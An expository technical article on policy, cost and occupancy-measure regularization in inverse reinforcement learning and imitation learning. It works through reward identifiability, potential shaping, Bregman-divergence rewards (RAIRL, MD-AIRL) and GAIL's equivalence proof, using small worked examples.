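# Regularizing the Policy, the Cost or the Occupancy Measure in Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning

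## Demonstrations, occupancy measures and the two kinds of penalty

In imitation learning, a program learns a skill from recordings of someone who already has it, such as a driver or a helicopter pilot. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses the same kind of recordings to infer a reward, a number for each action in each situation, under which the recorded behaviour is the best available. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), both as a way to learn from an expert and as a way to find out what a natural system is optimizing. Economists study the same problem under another name. In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Kang (2026) gives the examples of a labour economist who infers workers' preferences from the jobs they choose and a health economist who infers from treatment decisions how physicians weigh risk against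 benefit.

A finite set of recordings fits many ways of behaving, and even perfect knowledge of the behaviour fits infinitely many rewards. Researchers therefore add a penalty, or regularizer, of one of two kinds. A policy regularizer penalizes certain ways of choosing actions, such as very predictable ones, and is part of the model of the demonstrator. A cost is a negative reward, so a cost regularizer penalizes certain rewards, such as very large ones. It is the learner's own choice. Many methods use both kinds.

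### States, actions and returns

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, a distribution p₀ over starting states, a transition law P(s′|s,a) giving the probability of each next state, a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Another word for the transition law is the dynamics. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and its discounted return is the average, over the randomness in the policy and the dynamics, of

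(1 − γ) × [ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ].

A smaller γ puts more weight on early rewards. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights sum to one and does not affect which policy is best. When a reward is available, reinforcement learning searches for a policy with the highest return. In imitation learning and IRL, the learner has trajectories from an expert policy π_E instead of a reward.

The simplest way to use those trajectories is behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning to fit a policy that predicts the expert's action in each recorded state. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, which introduced the GAIL algorithm, Ho and Ermon (2016) point out that cloning tends to work only with a lot of data, because small mistakes carry the learner into states that the expert rarely visited, where it makes further mistakes. IRL avoids this compounding of errors because it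 scores whole trajectories, but many IRL algorithms have to solve a full reinforcement learning problem repeatedly in an inner loop.

### The occupancy measure

Most of the theory becomes simpler with a change of variable. The occupancy measure ρ of a policy is the discounted share of time that the policy spends on each state-action pair:

ρ(s,a) = (1 − γ) × Σₜ γᵗ × Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

Suppose a robot moves between two rooms. It starts in the left room, and at each step it can stay or cross to the other room. In the left room it does each with probability 1/2, and in the right room it always stays. If γ is 0.5, its occupancy measure is 1/3 on staying left, 1/3 on crossing from the left, 1/3 on staying right, and 0 on crossing back.

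Not every table of non-negative numbers is an occupancy measure, because the robot cannot spend time in a room without having got there. The restriction takes the form of one linear equation per state, the Bellman flow constraints:

Σₐ ρ(s,a) = (1 − γ) p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′,a′) ρ(s′,a′), with the last sum over all pairs (s′,a′).

The time in a state equals the time due to starting there plus the discounted time flowing into it. The time in the right room is 1/3. None of it comes from starting there, and the discounted inflow is 0.5 × (1/3 + 1/3) = 1/3.

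Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, proved that these constraints are the only ones needed. Any non-negative ρ that satisfies them is the occupancy measure of the policy π(a|s) = ρ(s,a) / Σₐ′ ρ(s,a′), and any policy with occupancy measure ρ must have these action probabilities. In the example, dividing 1/3 by the left room's total of 2/3 gives the fair coin's probability of 1/2. At states the policy never reaches, the formula divides zero by zero, so ρ does not determine the action probabilities there. For example, the occupancy measure of a robot that never leaves the left room gives no information about how it would behave in the right one. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assign equal probabilities to all actions at such states and note that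 the choice is arbitrary.

The change of variable makes the return linear in the occupancy measure. The return is the sum of r(s,a) ρ(s,a) over all pairs, written r·ρ, so finding the best policy for a known reward becomes a linear program. Syed and colleagues used this to learn from demonstrations with off-the-shelf solvers, up to two orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods in their experiments. Averaging the occupancy measures of two policies also gives the occupancy measure of picking one of them at random with equal probability, whereas averaging their action probabilities generally does not. Suppose the robot tosses a coin once, at the start, between "always stay left" and "cross immediately and stay right". The averaged occupancy measure is 1/2 on staying left, 1/4 on crossing and 1/4 on staying right. The policy that produces it stays with probability 2/3 at each step in the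 left room, rather than the 1/2 given by averaging the action probabilities.

### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

An occupancy measure sums to one, so a constant reward c gives every policy the same return, c. Every policy, including the expert's, is then optimal, so the constant reward formally solves the IRL problem without explaining the expert's behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace this observation to Russell in 1998. They add a less trivial case, in which the expert has a single best action in each state and any reward that is positive on those actions and zero on all others also fits.

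Potential shaping is a subtler source of ambiguity, and it survives most attempts to remove it. Choose any function Φ of the state, and replace r by

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s),

where the expectation is over the next state s′. The result, which Cao and colleagues credit to a 1999 paper by Ng and co-authors, is that r and r′ have the same optimal policies. The flow constraints give a short proof. Multiply the constraint for each state by Φ(s) and add them up. The terms rearrange to show that the added reward contributes −(1 − γ) times the average of Φ over starting states, and no policy can influence where it starts. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this geometrically: shaping terms are perpendicular to the set of occupancy measures, so adding one leaves the difference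 in return between any two policies unchanged.

In the two-room building, suppose the true reward is 1 for staying in the left room and 0 for everything else, and let Φ be 0 in the left room and 10 in the right.

| Room and action | Occupancy of the coin-tossing policy | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, stay | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Left, cross | 1/3 | 0 | 5 |
| Right, stay | 1/3 | 0 | −5 |
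| Right, cross | 0 | 0 | −10 |

The coin-tossing policy has a return of 1/3 under both reward columns, although the columns seem to describe different tasks. The losses in the right room exactly cancel the bonus of 5 for crossing, and the same holds for every other policy. All rewards that differ only by a term that cancels in this way, under given dynamics, form a shaping class.

### One objective with two penalties

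With rewards instead of costs, and with occupancy measures that sum to one, a single objective covers the central methods of the field:

maximize over r, minimize over ρ:  (ρ_E − ρ)·r + Ω̄(ρ) − ψ(r).

Here ρ_E is the expert's occupancy measure, estimated in practice from discounted counts in the demonstrations, and ρ ranges over all measures that satisfy the flow constraints. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) write the objective in this form in *IQ-Learn*, with Shannon entropy in the middle term. Ho and Ermon use costs instead of rewards, which flips signs, and omit the factor 1 − γ, which rescales the terms.

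The term (ρ_E − ρ)·r is the expert's return minus the learner's return under a candidate reward r. Minimizing over ρ gives the learner's highest return under that reward, and maximizing over r gives a reward for which this highest return exceeds the expert's by as little as possible.

Ω̄(ρ), read "Omega-bar", is the policy regularizer Ω averaged over the states that the policy visits:

Ω̄(ρ) = Σₛ ρ(s) Ω(π(·|s)), where ρ(s) = Σₐ ρ(s,a).

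The usual Ω is negative Shannon entropy, Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is lowest when all actions are equally likely. For a fixed r, minimizing over ρ is equivalent to maximizing r·ρ − Ω̄(ρ), a reinforcement learning problem with a bonus for randomness. The expert is assumed to have solved this problem. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved in 2023 that Ω̄ is convex in ρ whenever Ω is convex, and strictly convex whenever Ω is strictly convex; earlier proofs had covered special cases such as entropy. Strict convexity leaves exactly one optimal policy for each reward, so a constant reward no longer fits every expert. Under the entropy penalty, it fits only an expert who picks actions uniformly at random.

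The term −ψ(r) penalizes the reward the learner infers. Without this term, the inner minimum is at most Ω̄(ρ_E), because setting ρ = ρ_E makes the return term vanish and leaves Ω̄(ρ_E). The minimum equals Ω̄(ρ_E) exactly when no policy beats the expert under r, so the maximizing rewards are precisely those for which the expert is optimal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed this in a more general setting with safety constraints. With ψ included, the learner may choose a reward under which the expert is slightly less than optimal, if that reward has a sufficiently smaller penalty.

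Neither penalty automatically removes shaping. Ω̄ does not contain r, and a shaping term shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so the regularized optimum does not change. For the entropy penalty, Cao and colleagues count how many numbers remain undetermined. With n states and k actions, a reward has nk free numbers, but a policy has only n(k − 1) because the probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one value of Φ per state. A suitable ψ can select one member of the shaping class, but the selection reflects the learner's preference and is not evidence about the expert's.

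### From a penalty on rewards to a distance

The convex conjugate of a function ψ is

ψ*(x) = the maximum over y of xy − ψ(y).

For a squared penalty in one variable, ψ(y) = αy² with α > 0, the expression xy − αy² is largest at y = x/(2α), so the conjugate is x²/(4α). A squared penalty on y thus becomes a squared penalty on x, which weakens as α grows. If ψ is instead a hard limit, zero for y between −R and R and infinite outside, the maximum is at y = R or y = −R, depending on the sign of x, and the conjugate is R|x|. With no penalty, the conjugate is zero at x = 0 and infinite everywhere else.

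In the objective, y is the reward on a state-action pair and x is the difference ρ_E − ρ on that pair. Since the objective is convex in ρ and concave in r, the order of maximization and minimization can, under mild conditions, be exchanged. Maximizing over r first then gives

minimize over ρ:  Ω̄(ρ) + ψ*(ρ_E − ρ).

Ho and Ermon proved that a learner implicitly solves this problem when it runs IRL with penalty ψ and then trains a policy on the resulting reward. The penalty on rewards becomes a distance, not necessarily symmetric, between the learner's and the expert's occupancy measures. With no penalty, the learner must match ρ_E exactly. Ho and Ermon consider this useless in large environments, because a finite sample misses most state-action pairs and exact matching would forbid the learner from ever visiting them. If the reward's absolute value is limited to R, the distance is R times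 the sum of absolute differences between the two measures. If the penalty is the squared reward averaged over the expert's state-action pairs, the distance is a multiple of the chi-squared divergence. Garg and colleagues use this pairing in IQ-Learn.

After this step both penalties are functions of ρ, but only ψ* also depends on ρ_E. Ω̄ is a sum of per-state penalties weighted by how often the learner visits each state, and each penalty depends only on the learner's action probabilities in that state. ψ* compares the learner with the expert at each state-action pair, so it also compares which states they visit. In the two-room example with γ = 0.99, consider an expert who always stays in the left room and a learner who copies this almost perfectly, but crosses with probability 0.01 at each step and never comes back. Under the entropy penalty, Ω̄ is 0 for the expert and about −0.03 for the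 learner. Yet the learner spends half of its discounted time in the wrong room, and the absolute differences between the two occupancy measures sum to about 1.0, out of a maximum of 2.

### Three things a method can return

Some methods return a policy and nothing else of lasting use. Ho and Ermon defend this by arguing that people often judge IRL algorithms by the policies they lead to, so learning a reward may be unnecessary computation. A policy is enough for a robot that will do the same job in the same building.

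A second possible product is a reward that someone can use to train a new policy from scratch in the same environment. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) consider ambiguity harmless if every reward compatible with the data leads to the same result in the intended use. Shaping is therefore harmless for this use, because all rewards in the shaping class have the same optimal policies. But good imitation doesn't guarantee a reward that can train a new policy. In the squared-penalty example, the maximizing reward is x/(2α), which is zero wherever the learner matches the expert. If the learner matched the expert perfectly, the reward would be zero everywhere and couldn't be used to train a new policy.

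The most demanding goal is to recover a reward that still works when the dynamics change. Cao and colleagues connect this goal to the Lucas critique in economics, the argument that people change their decision rules when economic policy changes, so a model fitted to their old behaviour mispredicts their new behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour make the goal precise by requiring that, for each new transition law considered, the optimal policy for the recovered reward come within ε of the best achievable return under the expert's true reward, with the regularizer included in both.

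A shaped reward can fail this standard badly, because the expectation over s′ in the shaping term is computed under the old dynamics. If the door between the two rooms is locked, an attempt to cross leaves the robot in the left room. Under the true reward, staying put still returns 1 and pushing at the door returns 0. Under the shaped reward from the table, staying returns 1 and pushing returns 5, because the robot receives the bonus for crossing at every step and never reaches the room where the shaping term would subtract it.

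## Penalties on the policy and the reward they imply

A policy regularizer Ω is an assumption about how the expert turns rewards into action probabilities. Under this assumption, each reward has exactly one optimal policy, and an explicit formula gives a reward for which a given policy is optimal. The formula depends on Ω, so two learners that observe the same expert but assume different regularizers will infer different rewards.

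### One optimal policy for each reward

Reinforcement learning algorithms with a bonus for randomness were common before there was a general theory, and each had its own analysis. *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin, 2019) gave a single analysis for any strongly convex penalty Ω, meaning one that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction.

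The theory uses two functions. The value V(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards minus penalties from state s onwards, by custom without the factor 1 − γ. The Q-function adds the reward for an action to the discounted value of the state that follows:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)].

In an ordinary MDP, an optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q, and if two actions tie, any split between them is equally good. In a regularized MDP, the policy in each state solves

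maximize over π(·|s):  Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a) − Ω(π(·|s)).

Because the penalty Ω is strictly convex, at most one action distribution at state s maximizes expected Q minus the penalty. If two different distributions did, their average would have an expected Q equal to the average of theirs but a penalty strictly below the average of theirs, so it would have a higher objective value than either. The maximum value is the convex conjugate Ω*(Q(s,·)), and the gradient of Ω* at Q(s,·) is the distribution that attains it.

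To go from a single state to the whole problem, we can start from any guess at V, compute Q, replace V(s) with Ω*(Q(s,·)), and repeat. Geist and colleagues prove that each round multiplies the largest difference between two guesses by at most γ. Every starting guess therefore converges to the same V, and the corresponding policy is the only optimal one.

With negative Shannon entropy as the penalty, the optimal policy is the softmax, in which π(a|s) is proportional to exp Q(s,a). It is still a standard model of the expert, and *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it. Tsallis entropy is a family of alternatives with two constants, q and k:

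Tsallis entropy = k/(q − 1) × (1 − Σₐ π(a|s)^q).

With k = 1, Tsallis entropy approaches Shannon entropy as q approaches 1. At q = 2, the penalty is Σₐ π(a|s)² − 1, and the optimal policy can give bad actions a probability of exactly zero. For two actions with Q-values of 3 and 0, the softmax policy that results from Shannon entropy gives probabilities of about 0.95 and 0.05, whereas the Tsallis policy always takes the better action. If the Q-values are 1 and 0, the probabilities are nearly the same, at about 0.73 and 0.27 under Shannon entropy and 0.75 and 0.25 under Tsallis entropy.

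Geist and colleagues bound how much ordinary reward is lost by adding the penalty. For normalized returns, the regularized optimum falls short of the best achievable return by at most the difference between the largest and smallest values of Ω. For Shannon entropy with four actions, this difference is log 4, or about 1.39. Weighting Ω by λ multiplies the bound by λ.

With either entropy, a constant reward can no longer explain an expert who prefers some actions to others, so Geist and colleagues regard IRL as well-posed in this framework. This claim is too strong if "well-posed" means having only one solution, because potential shaping still leaves the optimal policy unchanged, as they note.

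### Reading a reward off the expert's policy

Geist and colleagues also gave a recipe for going from a policy to a reward. Find a function Q̂ for which the expert's policy solves the maximization above in every state, and set

r̂(s,a) = Q̂(s,a) − γ E[Ω*(Q̂(s′,·))].

They called the result "not very practical". Jeon, Su and colleagues identify two obstacles in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Computing the expectation over s′ requires knowing the dynamics, and finding Q̂ requires a formula linking Q-values to policies, which exists for only a few penalties.

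They remove both. Shaping the reward with Φ(s) = Ω*(Q̂(s,·)) cancels the next-state term and leaves Q̂(s,a) − Ω*(Q̂(s,·)), which doesn't involve the dynamics. For Q̂ itself, they take the gradient of Ω at the expert's action probabilities. The result is

t(s,a) = ∇Ω(π_E)(a) − Σₐ′ π_E(a′|s) ∇Ω(π_E)(a′) + Ω(π_E),

where Ω and its gradient are evaluated at π_E(·|s). The leading term is the marginal penalty, the rate at which the penalty grows as the expert puts more weight on action a. An expert who accepts a high marginal penalty for an action must be getting a high reward for it. The other two terms are the same for every action in a state and only set the overall level.

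A short calculation shows why t works. Take a learner with policy π, average t over its actions in state s, and subtract its penalty:

Σₐ π(a|s) t(s,a) − Ω(π) = −[ Ω(π) − Ω(π_E) − ∇Ω(π_E)·(π − π_E) ].

The expression in square brackets is the Bregman divergence D_Ω(π‖π_E), the height of Ω at π above its tangent at π_E. A convex function never falls below its tangents, so the divergence is never negative, and for a strictly convex Ω it is zero only when π equals π_E. When Ω is negative Shannon entropy, the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ π log(π/π_E). When Ω is the Tsallis penalty with q = 2 and k = 1, it is the sum of squared differences between the two policies' probabilities.

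Adding up over time, the learner's regularized return under t is

− Σₛ ρ(s) D_Ω(π(·|s)‖π_E(·|s)).

Reinforcement learning on t is therefore a form of imitation. It minimizes the divergence from the expert's action probabilities, averaged over the states the learner visits. Behavioural cloning instead compares the learner with the expert in the expert's recorded states.

Training on t leads back to π_E under any dynamics, because at every step the expert's policy scores zero and any other policy scores zero or less. In this sense, t records the old policy regardless of its purpose. In the two-room building, a robot trained on t from the coin-tossing expert would still try to cross on half of its steps after someone locked the door.

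The other rewards in t's shaping class explain the expert equally well, but t is the easiest to compute. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) uses least squares to choose a different one.

The link between return and divergence also holds for rewards other than t. O'Donoghue (2022), in *On the connection between Bregman divergence and value*, considers any reward and its regularized optimal policy π*. If π* gives every action some probability, another policy's regularized return is lower than that of π* by exactly that policy's average Bregman divergence from π*. If π* never takes some actions, the gap can be larger than the divergence, because the reward for an unused action can be arbitrarily low without changing π*.

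### The same behaviour under two penalties

Jeon and colleagues use a four-armed bandit, which has one state and four actions. Their expert picks the actions with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The reward t is the gradient of the penalty Ω, minus that gradient's mean under the expert's policy, plus Ω itself. For Shannon entropy, Ω is Σ p log p and its gradient is log p + 1, so t = log p. For Tsallis entropy with q = 2 and k = 1, Ω is 0.30 − 1 = −0.7. Its gradient is 2p, which has mean 2 × 0.30 = 0.6, so t = 2p − 0.6 − 0.7 = 2p − 1.3.

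The table gives both rewards. The last two columns give the policies that result from combining each reward with the other penalty.

| Expert's probability | Shannon reward | Tsallis reward | Policy from Tsallis reward, Shannon penalty | Policy from Shannon reward, Tsallis penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.30 | −1.1 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −1.61 | −0.9 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | −1.20 | −0.7 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
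| 0.4 | −0.92 | −0.5 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Both rewards rank the arms in the same order, but the gaps between arms differ. Under Shannon entropy, the gap between the two worst arms is 0.69 and the gap between the two best is 0.29. Under Tsallis entropy, the gap between each arm and the next is 0.2. Shaping can't explain the difference, because with only one state it just adds a constant to the reward. More data on this expert wouldn't show which reward is right, because each one reproduces the expert's probabilities exactly when paired with its own penalty.

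Neither reward reproduces the expert's policy when paired with the other's penalty. The Tsallis reward with a Shannon entropy penalty gives a flatter policy than the expert's, and the Shannon reward with a Tsallis entropy penalty gives a policy that never picks the first arm. With no penalty, both rewards lead to a policy that always picks the fourth arm. Reusing such a reward therefore requires keeping the same penalty with the same weight. Weighting Ω by λ multiplies t by λ, so the behaviour determines the scale of the reward only relative to that of the penalty.

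### Learning the reward from samples

The formula for t requires the expert's action probabilities, but a learner usually has only trajectories. Jeon and colleagues' algorithm, regularized adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (RAIRL), estimates the reward and the policy together. Each iteration has three steps.

The learner begins by running its current policy π and collecting state-action pairs. It then trains a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability that a given pair came from the expert. The discriminator has the form

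D(s,a) = σ( r(s,a) − t(s,a;π) ),  with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

where t(s,a;π) is the formula above applied to the learner's own policy, and r is a neural network. Only r changes in this step. The best possible classifier has log-odds of log(ρ_E/ρ), so the best r is

r(s,a) = t(s,a;π) + log( ρ_E(s,a)/ρ(s,a) ).

Finally, the learner uses reinforcement learning to improve its policy on r with the penalty Ω, and the cycle repeats. If the learner matches the expert, the logarithm is zero and r equals t(s,a;π_E), the reward the method is meant to find.

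Jeon and colleagues split the objective of the policy step into a Bregman divergence between the new policy and the current one, which discourages large changes, and a KL divergence between the learner's and the expert's occupancy measures, which pulls the learner towards the expert. The split is exact only while the estimated ratio ρ_E/ρ is up to date, and the estimate becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from the one that produced the samples. With Shannon entropy and a weight of 1, t(s,a;π) is log π(a|s), and RAIRL reduces to adversarial IRL (AIRL, 2018).

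The reward network is either a plain network that can output any number or a density-based model. The density-based model contains a network that outputs a probability distribution, and it applies the formula for t to that distribution, with a learned baseline for each state.

### What RAIRL recovered

In the bandit, Jeon and colleagues could compare the learned reward directly with t. They ran the test with Shannon entropy, Tsallis entropy and three penalties built from exponential, cosine and sine functions. For the expert above, which they call dense, both versions of the network recovered t.

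They also tried a sparse expert, with probabilities 0, 0, 1/3 and 2/3. The plain network got the rewards of the two unused arms wrong. By the end of training neither the expert nor the learner was pulling those arms, so the network had no samples to learn from. The density-based model got these rewards right without such data because its probabilities must sum to one, so once it has fitted the two arms in use, no probability is left for the others. With the Tsallis penalty at a weight of 1, t assigns −1.56 to each unused arm, and any lower reward would explain the expert just as well. With Shannon entropy, t is minus infinity there, and no finite reward makes the sparse expert exactly optimal.

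The next test, Bermuda World, has a continuous two-dimensional state and eight directions of movement. The learner starts somewhere on a line, and the expert heads for one of three targets, chosen at random but with a strong preference for nearby ones. Jeon and colleagues gave RAIRL 1,000 demonstrations. They measured the Bregman divergence between learner and expert, first during imitation and then for new, randomly initialized policies trained on the finished reward.

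The two networks did about equally well during imitation, but in the retraining test the density-based reward brought new policies closer to the expert than the plain one did. Imitation performance was therefore a poor guide to reward quality. Penalty weights above 1 also gave better rewards than the weight of 1 that AIRL uses. However, RAIRL's lowest divergence was only comparable to that of behavioural cloning, which Jeon and colleagues attribute to the large number of demonstrations. Its advantage over cloning in this environment was that it also recovered a reward.

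The hardest tests used four tasks (Hopper, Walker, HalfCheetah and Ant) in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which a policy controls the joints of simulated bodies, with 100 demonstrations. The actions are continuous, so the policies are Gaussian distributions, and Jeon and colleagues derived closed forms for the Tsallis entropies and divergences of these distributions. They compared q = 1, 1.5 and 2.

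RAIRL reached the expert's score on Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah with every q and both networks. On Ant it did not reach the expert's score within two million steps, and the plain network did much better than the density-based one, the reverse of the result in Bermuda World. Policies with equal scores also differed widely in how closely they matched the expert. In most cases, q = 2 gave the lowest divergence, even when divergence was measured with q = 1. Jeon and colleagues had expected this from the shape of the divergence. For a Gaussian expert, the region of low divergence around the expert's mean and standard deviation shrinks as q grows, so a policy must match the expert more closely to reach a low value.

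The retraining test failed on MuJoCo. When Jeon and colleagues trained new policies on the acquired rewards, the divergence from the expert did not properly decrease. They suspect the cause is that densities over continuous actions, unlike probabilities, can be much larger than one, which makes the training signal erratic. The penalty weight may also have contributed, since it was 5 in the bandit but between one millionth and one ten-thousandth on MuJoCo. Because t is proportional to the weight, the rewards left after successful imitation would have differed very little from one another, and small errors in the network could have hidden the differences. The evidence that RAIRL recovers a reward fit for training new policies therefore comes from problems with a handful of discrete actions.

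### Smaller steps with mirror descent

RAIRL's reward depends on an estimate of the expert, and with few demonstrations the estimate is noisy. Han, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation via Mirror Descent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep the formula for t but move towards the estimated expert gradually. Mirror descent is an optimization method that measures the size of its steps with a Bregman divergence. In each state, their update finds the distribution π that minimizes

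η D_Ω(π‖π̂_E) + (1 − η) D_Ω(π‖π_old),

where π̂_E is the current estimate of the expert, π_old is the learner's current policy, and η is the step size. The new reward is t computed from the minimizer.

Suppose the learner currently picks the four arms uniformly, the estimate is 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and η is 1/2. With the Tsallis penalty at q = 2, the minimizer is the average of the two distributions, which is 0.175, 0.225, 0.275 and 0.325. The best and worst arms differ in reward by 0.3 instead of 0.6. With Shannon entropy, the minimizer is a normalized geometric average, which is similar here but assigns zero probability to any arm that has zero probability in either distribution.

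Han and colleagues prove convergence in two situations. If some policy available to the learner matches the estimated expert perfectly, a constant step size is enough and the error shrinks geometrically. If the estimates keep fluctuating, the steps must shrink towards zero while their sum grows without limit, and with a suitable schedule the error falls in proportion to 1/T after T updates. The proofs require a bounded divergence, which Shannon entropy violates when a probability approaches zero, so they exclude policies where this happens. When the estimates fluctuate, the learner converges to a kind of average of them, so small steps remove noise but do not correct an estimate that is consistently wrong.

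The MD-AIRL algorithm did better than the density-based version of RAIRL in 30 of 32 MuJoCo configurations, which used either 4 or 100 demonstration episodes, but the differences were often small relative to the spread between runs. On Walker with heavily corrupted demonstrations and a Tsallis penalty, for example, RAIRL averaged 2,435 with a spread of 1,555, and MD-AIRL averaged 3,094 with a spread of 964. In bandits with 1,000 arms, the gain was clear for Tsallis entropy, where the divergence fell by more than half, but doubtful for Shannon entropy.

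The MuJoCo scores come from policies trained alongside the reward, so they are not evidence about RAIRL's failure in retraining. MD-AIRL's reward also includes a term for each state, the logarithm of the ratio of the expert's visit frequency to the learner's. This term vanishes once the two visit every state equally often. Han and colleagues acknowledge this "impurity" as a limitation.

### The divergence between occupancy measures

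Jeon and colleagues restate their result in terms of occupancy measures. Recall that Ω̄(ρ) is the policy penalty averaged over the states that the policy visits. Adding a little occupancy to the pair (s,a) changes Ω̄ in two ways. The policy spends more time in s, which costs Ω(π(·|s)), and its action probabilities in s shift towards a, which changes the penalty by the gradient for a minus the average gradient. The sum of the two effects is the formula for t, so

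t(s,a) = ∇Ω̄(ρ_E)(s,a).

Maximizing the regularized return under this reward is the same as minimizing D_Ω̄(ρ‖ρ_E), the Bregman divergence that Ω̄ generates between occupancy measures.

The restatement requires Ω̄ to be strictly convex, which it is whenever Ω is. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) extend the identity to any reward, showing that the gap in regularized return between a policy and the optimal one equals the divergence D_Ω̄ between their occupancy measures. They assume that every policy visits every state and that Ω is steep, so that the optimal policy gives every action positive probability. Steepness also affects how much of the reward can be inferred from the expert's behaviour.

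D_Ω̄ compares occupancy measures, but it equals the earlier sum, Σₛ ρ(s) D_Ω(π‖π_E), so it adds no penalty for visiting the wrong states. Suppose the robot that should always stay in the left room crosses with probability 0.01 at each step, that γ = 0.99, and that both the robot and the expert would always stay in the right room once there. The Tsallis divergence in the left room is 0.01² + 0.01² = 0.0002. The robot spends about half its discounted time there, so D_Ω̄ is about 0.0001, even though the robot spends the other half in a room that the expert never enters. The KL divergence between full occupancy measures, which RAIRL also reduces during training, does include a term for the states, because it equals the KL divergence between the two state distributions plus the Shannon version of D_Ω̄.

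Many imitation methods minimize an f-divergence, which has the form

Σ ρ_E(s,a) f( ρ(s,a)/ρ_E(s,a) )

for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. Both Jeon and colleagues and Han and colleagues note that Bregman divergences do not cover this family. The reason is visible in the definition. For a fixed expert, a Bregman divergence is a convex function of ρ plus a linear function of ρ. Replacing the expert with another changes only the linear part, because the convex function was chosen without reference to any expert. KL divergence passes this test: it is the sum of ρ log ρ, which does not involve the expert, minus the sum of ρ log ρ_E, which is linear in ρ. The chi-squared divergence, Σ (ρ − ρ_E)²/ρ_E, fails it, because the coefficient of ρ² is 1/ρ_E and so changes with the expert.

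The same limit applies to any method that assumes a policy penalty and trains on one fixed reward. The expert's data affect the objective only through the reward, and the return is linear in ρ, so the data can change the objective's linear term but not its curvature. A penalty on the cost avoids this limit because its conjugate ψ* can be a nonlinear function of ρ and ρ_E together.

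## Penalties on the cost and generative adversarial imitation learning

Ho and Ermon state in Proposition 3.2 of their paper that two methods of learning from demonstrations produce the same policy. The learner can run IRL with a penalty ψ on the reward and then run reinforcement learning on the reward it finds, or it can minimize the conjugate ψ*(ρ_E − ρ) minus the policy's entropy without ever computing that reward. Each choice of ψ therefore defines an imitation algorithm, and GAIL comes from a ψ whose conjugate a classifier can estimate.

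### Why both routes end at the same policy

The policy regularizer in the proposition is negative Shannon entropy, so the joint objective is

L(ρ,r) = (ρ_E − ρ)·r − H(ρ) − ψ(r).

Here H(ρ) is the causal entropy, the average entropy of the policy's action probabilities over the states it visits. Ho and Ermon use costs instead of rewards, which changes ψ*(ρ_E − ρ) to ψ*(ρ − ρ_E) but leaves its value the same.

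The indirect route finds a reward r̃ that maximizes min_ρ L(ρ, r), and then an occupancy measure ρ̃ that minimizes L(ρ, r̃). The direct route maximizes L over r first, which replaces the reward terms with ψ*(ρ_E − ρ), and then finds an occupancy measure ρ_A that minimizes ψ*(ρ_E − ρ) − H(ρ). The task is to show that ρ̃ = ρ_A.

Convexity allows the learner to swap the order of the two optimizations. The flow constraints are linear, so the occupancy measures form a convex set, which is also closed and bounded. L is convex in ρ because negative causal entropy is, and concave in r because ψ is convex. Under these conditions, a minimax theorem guarantees that both orders give the same value, v. L(ρ_A,r̃) is at most v, because v is the maximum of L(ρ_A,r) over r, and at least v, because v is the minimum of L(ρ,r̃) over ρ. It therefore equals v, so ρ_A minimizes L(ρ,r̃), as ρ̃ does. The pair (ρ_A,r̃)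 is called a saddle point.

The last step requires strict convexity. Negative causal entropy is strictly convex in ρ, so L(ρ,r̃) has only one minimizer, and ρ̃ must equal ρ_A.

This step fails without the entropy term. In the four-armed bandit with a squared penalty on the reward, giving some arms a higher reward than others raises the learner's best return by at least as much as the expert's and also incurs the penalty. IRL therefore returns a reward of zero for every arm. Every policy is then optimal, so reinforcement learning may return any of them, whereas the direct route still returns the expert's probabilities.

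The proof gives an occupancy measure, which determines the policy only in the states it visits. How the policy behaves in other states doesn't matter for a single learner in an unchanged environment, but it can matter in games. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, adapt an example in which two experts play a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by deviating alone. The learners match the experts' occupancy measure exactly but behave differently in a state the experts never visit. When rewards are either 0 or 1, one player can then gain at least γ in normalized return by steering the game to that state.

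### No penalty on the reward

If ψ is constant, the conjugate is infinite unless ρ equals ρ_E, and the direct problem becomes

minimize −H(ρ), subject to ρ(s,a) = ρ_E(s,a) for every pair.

Ho and Ermon conclude that IRL is the dual of an occupancy-matching problem. In constrained optimization, each constraint has a Lagrange multiplier that sets the penalty for violating it. In the occupancy-matching problem, the multipliers are the rewards, or the costs in Ho and Ermon's sign convention. IRL finds these multipliers, and reinforcement learning uses them to find a policy whose occupancy measure matches the expert's.

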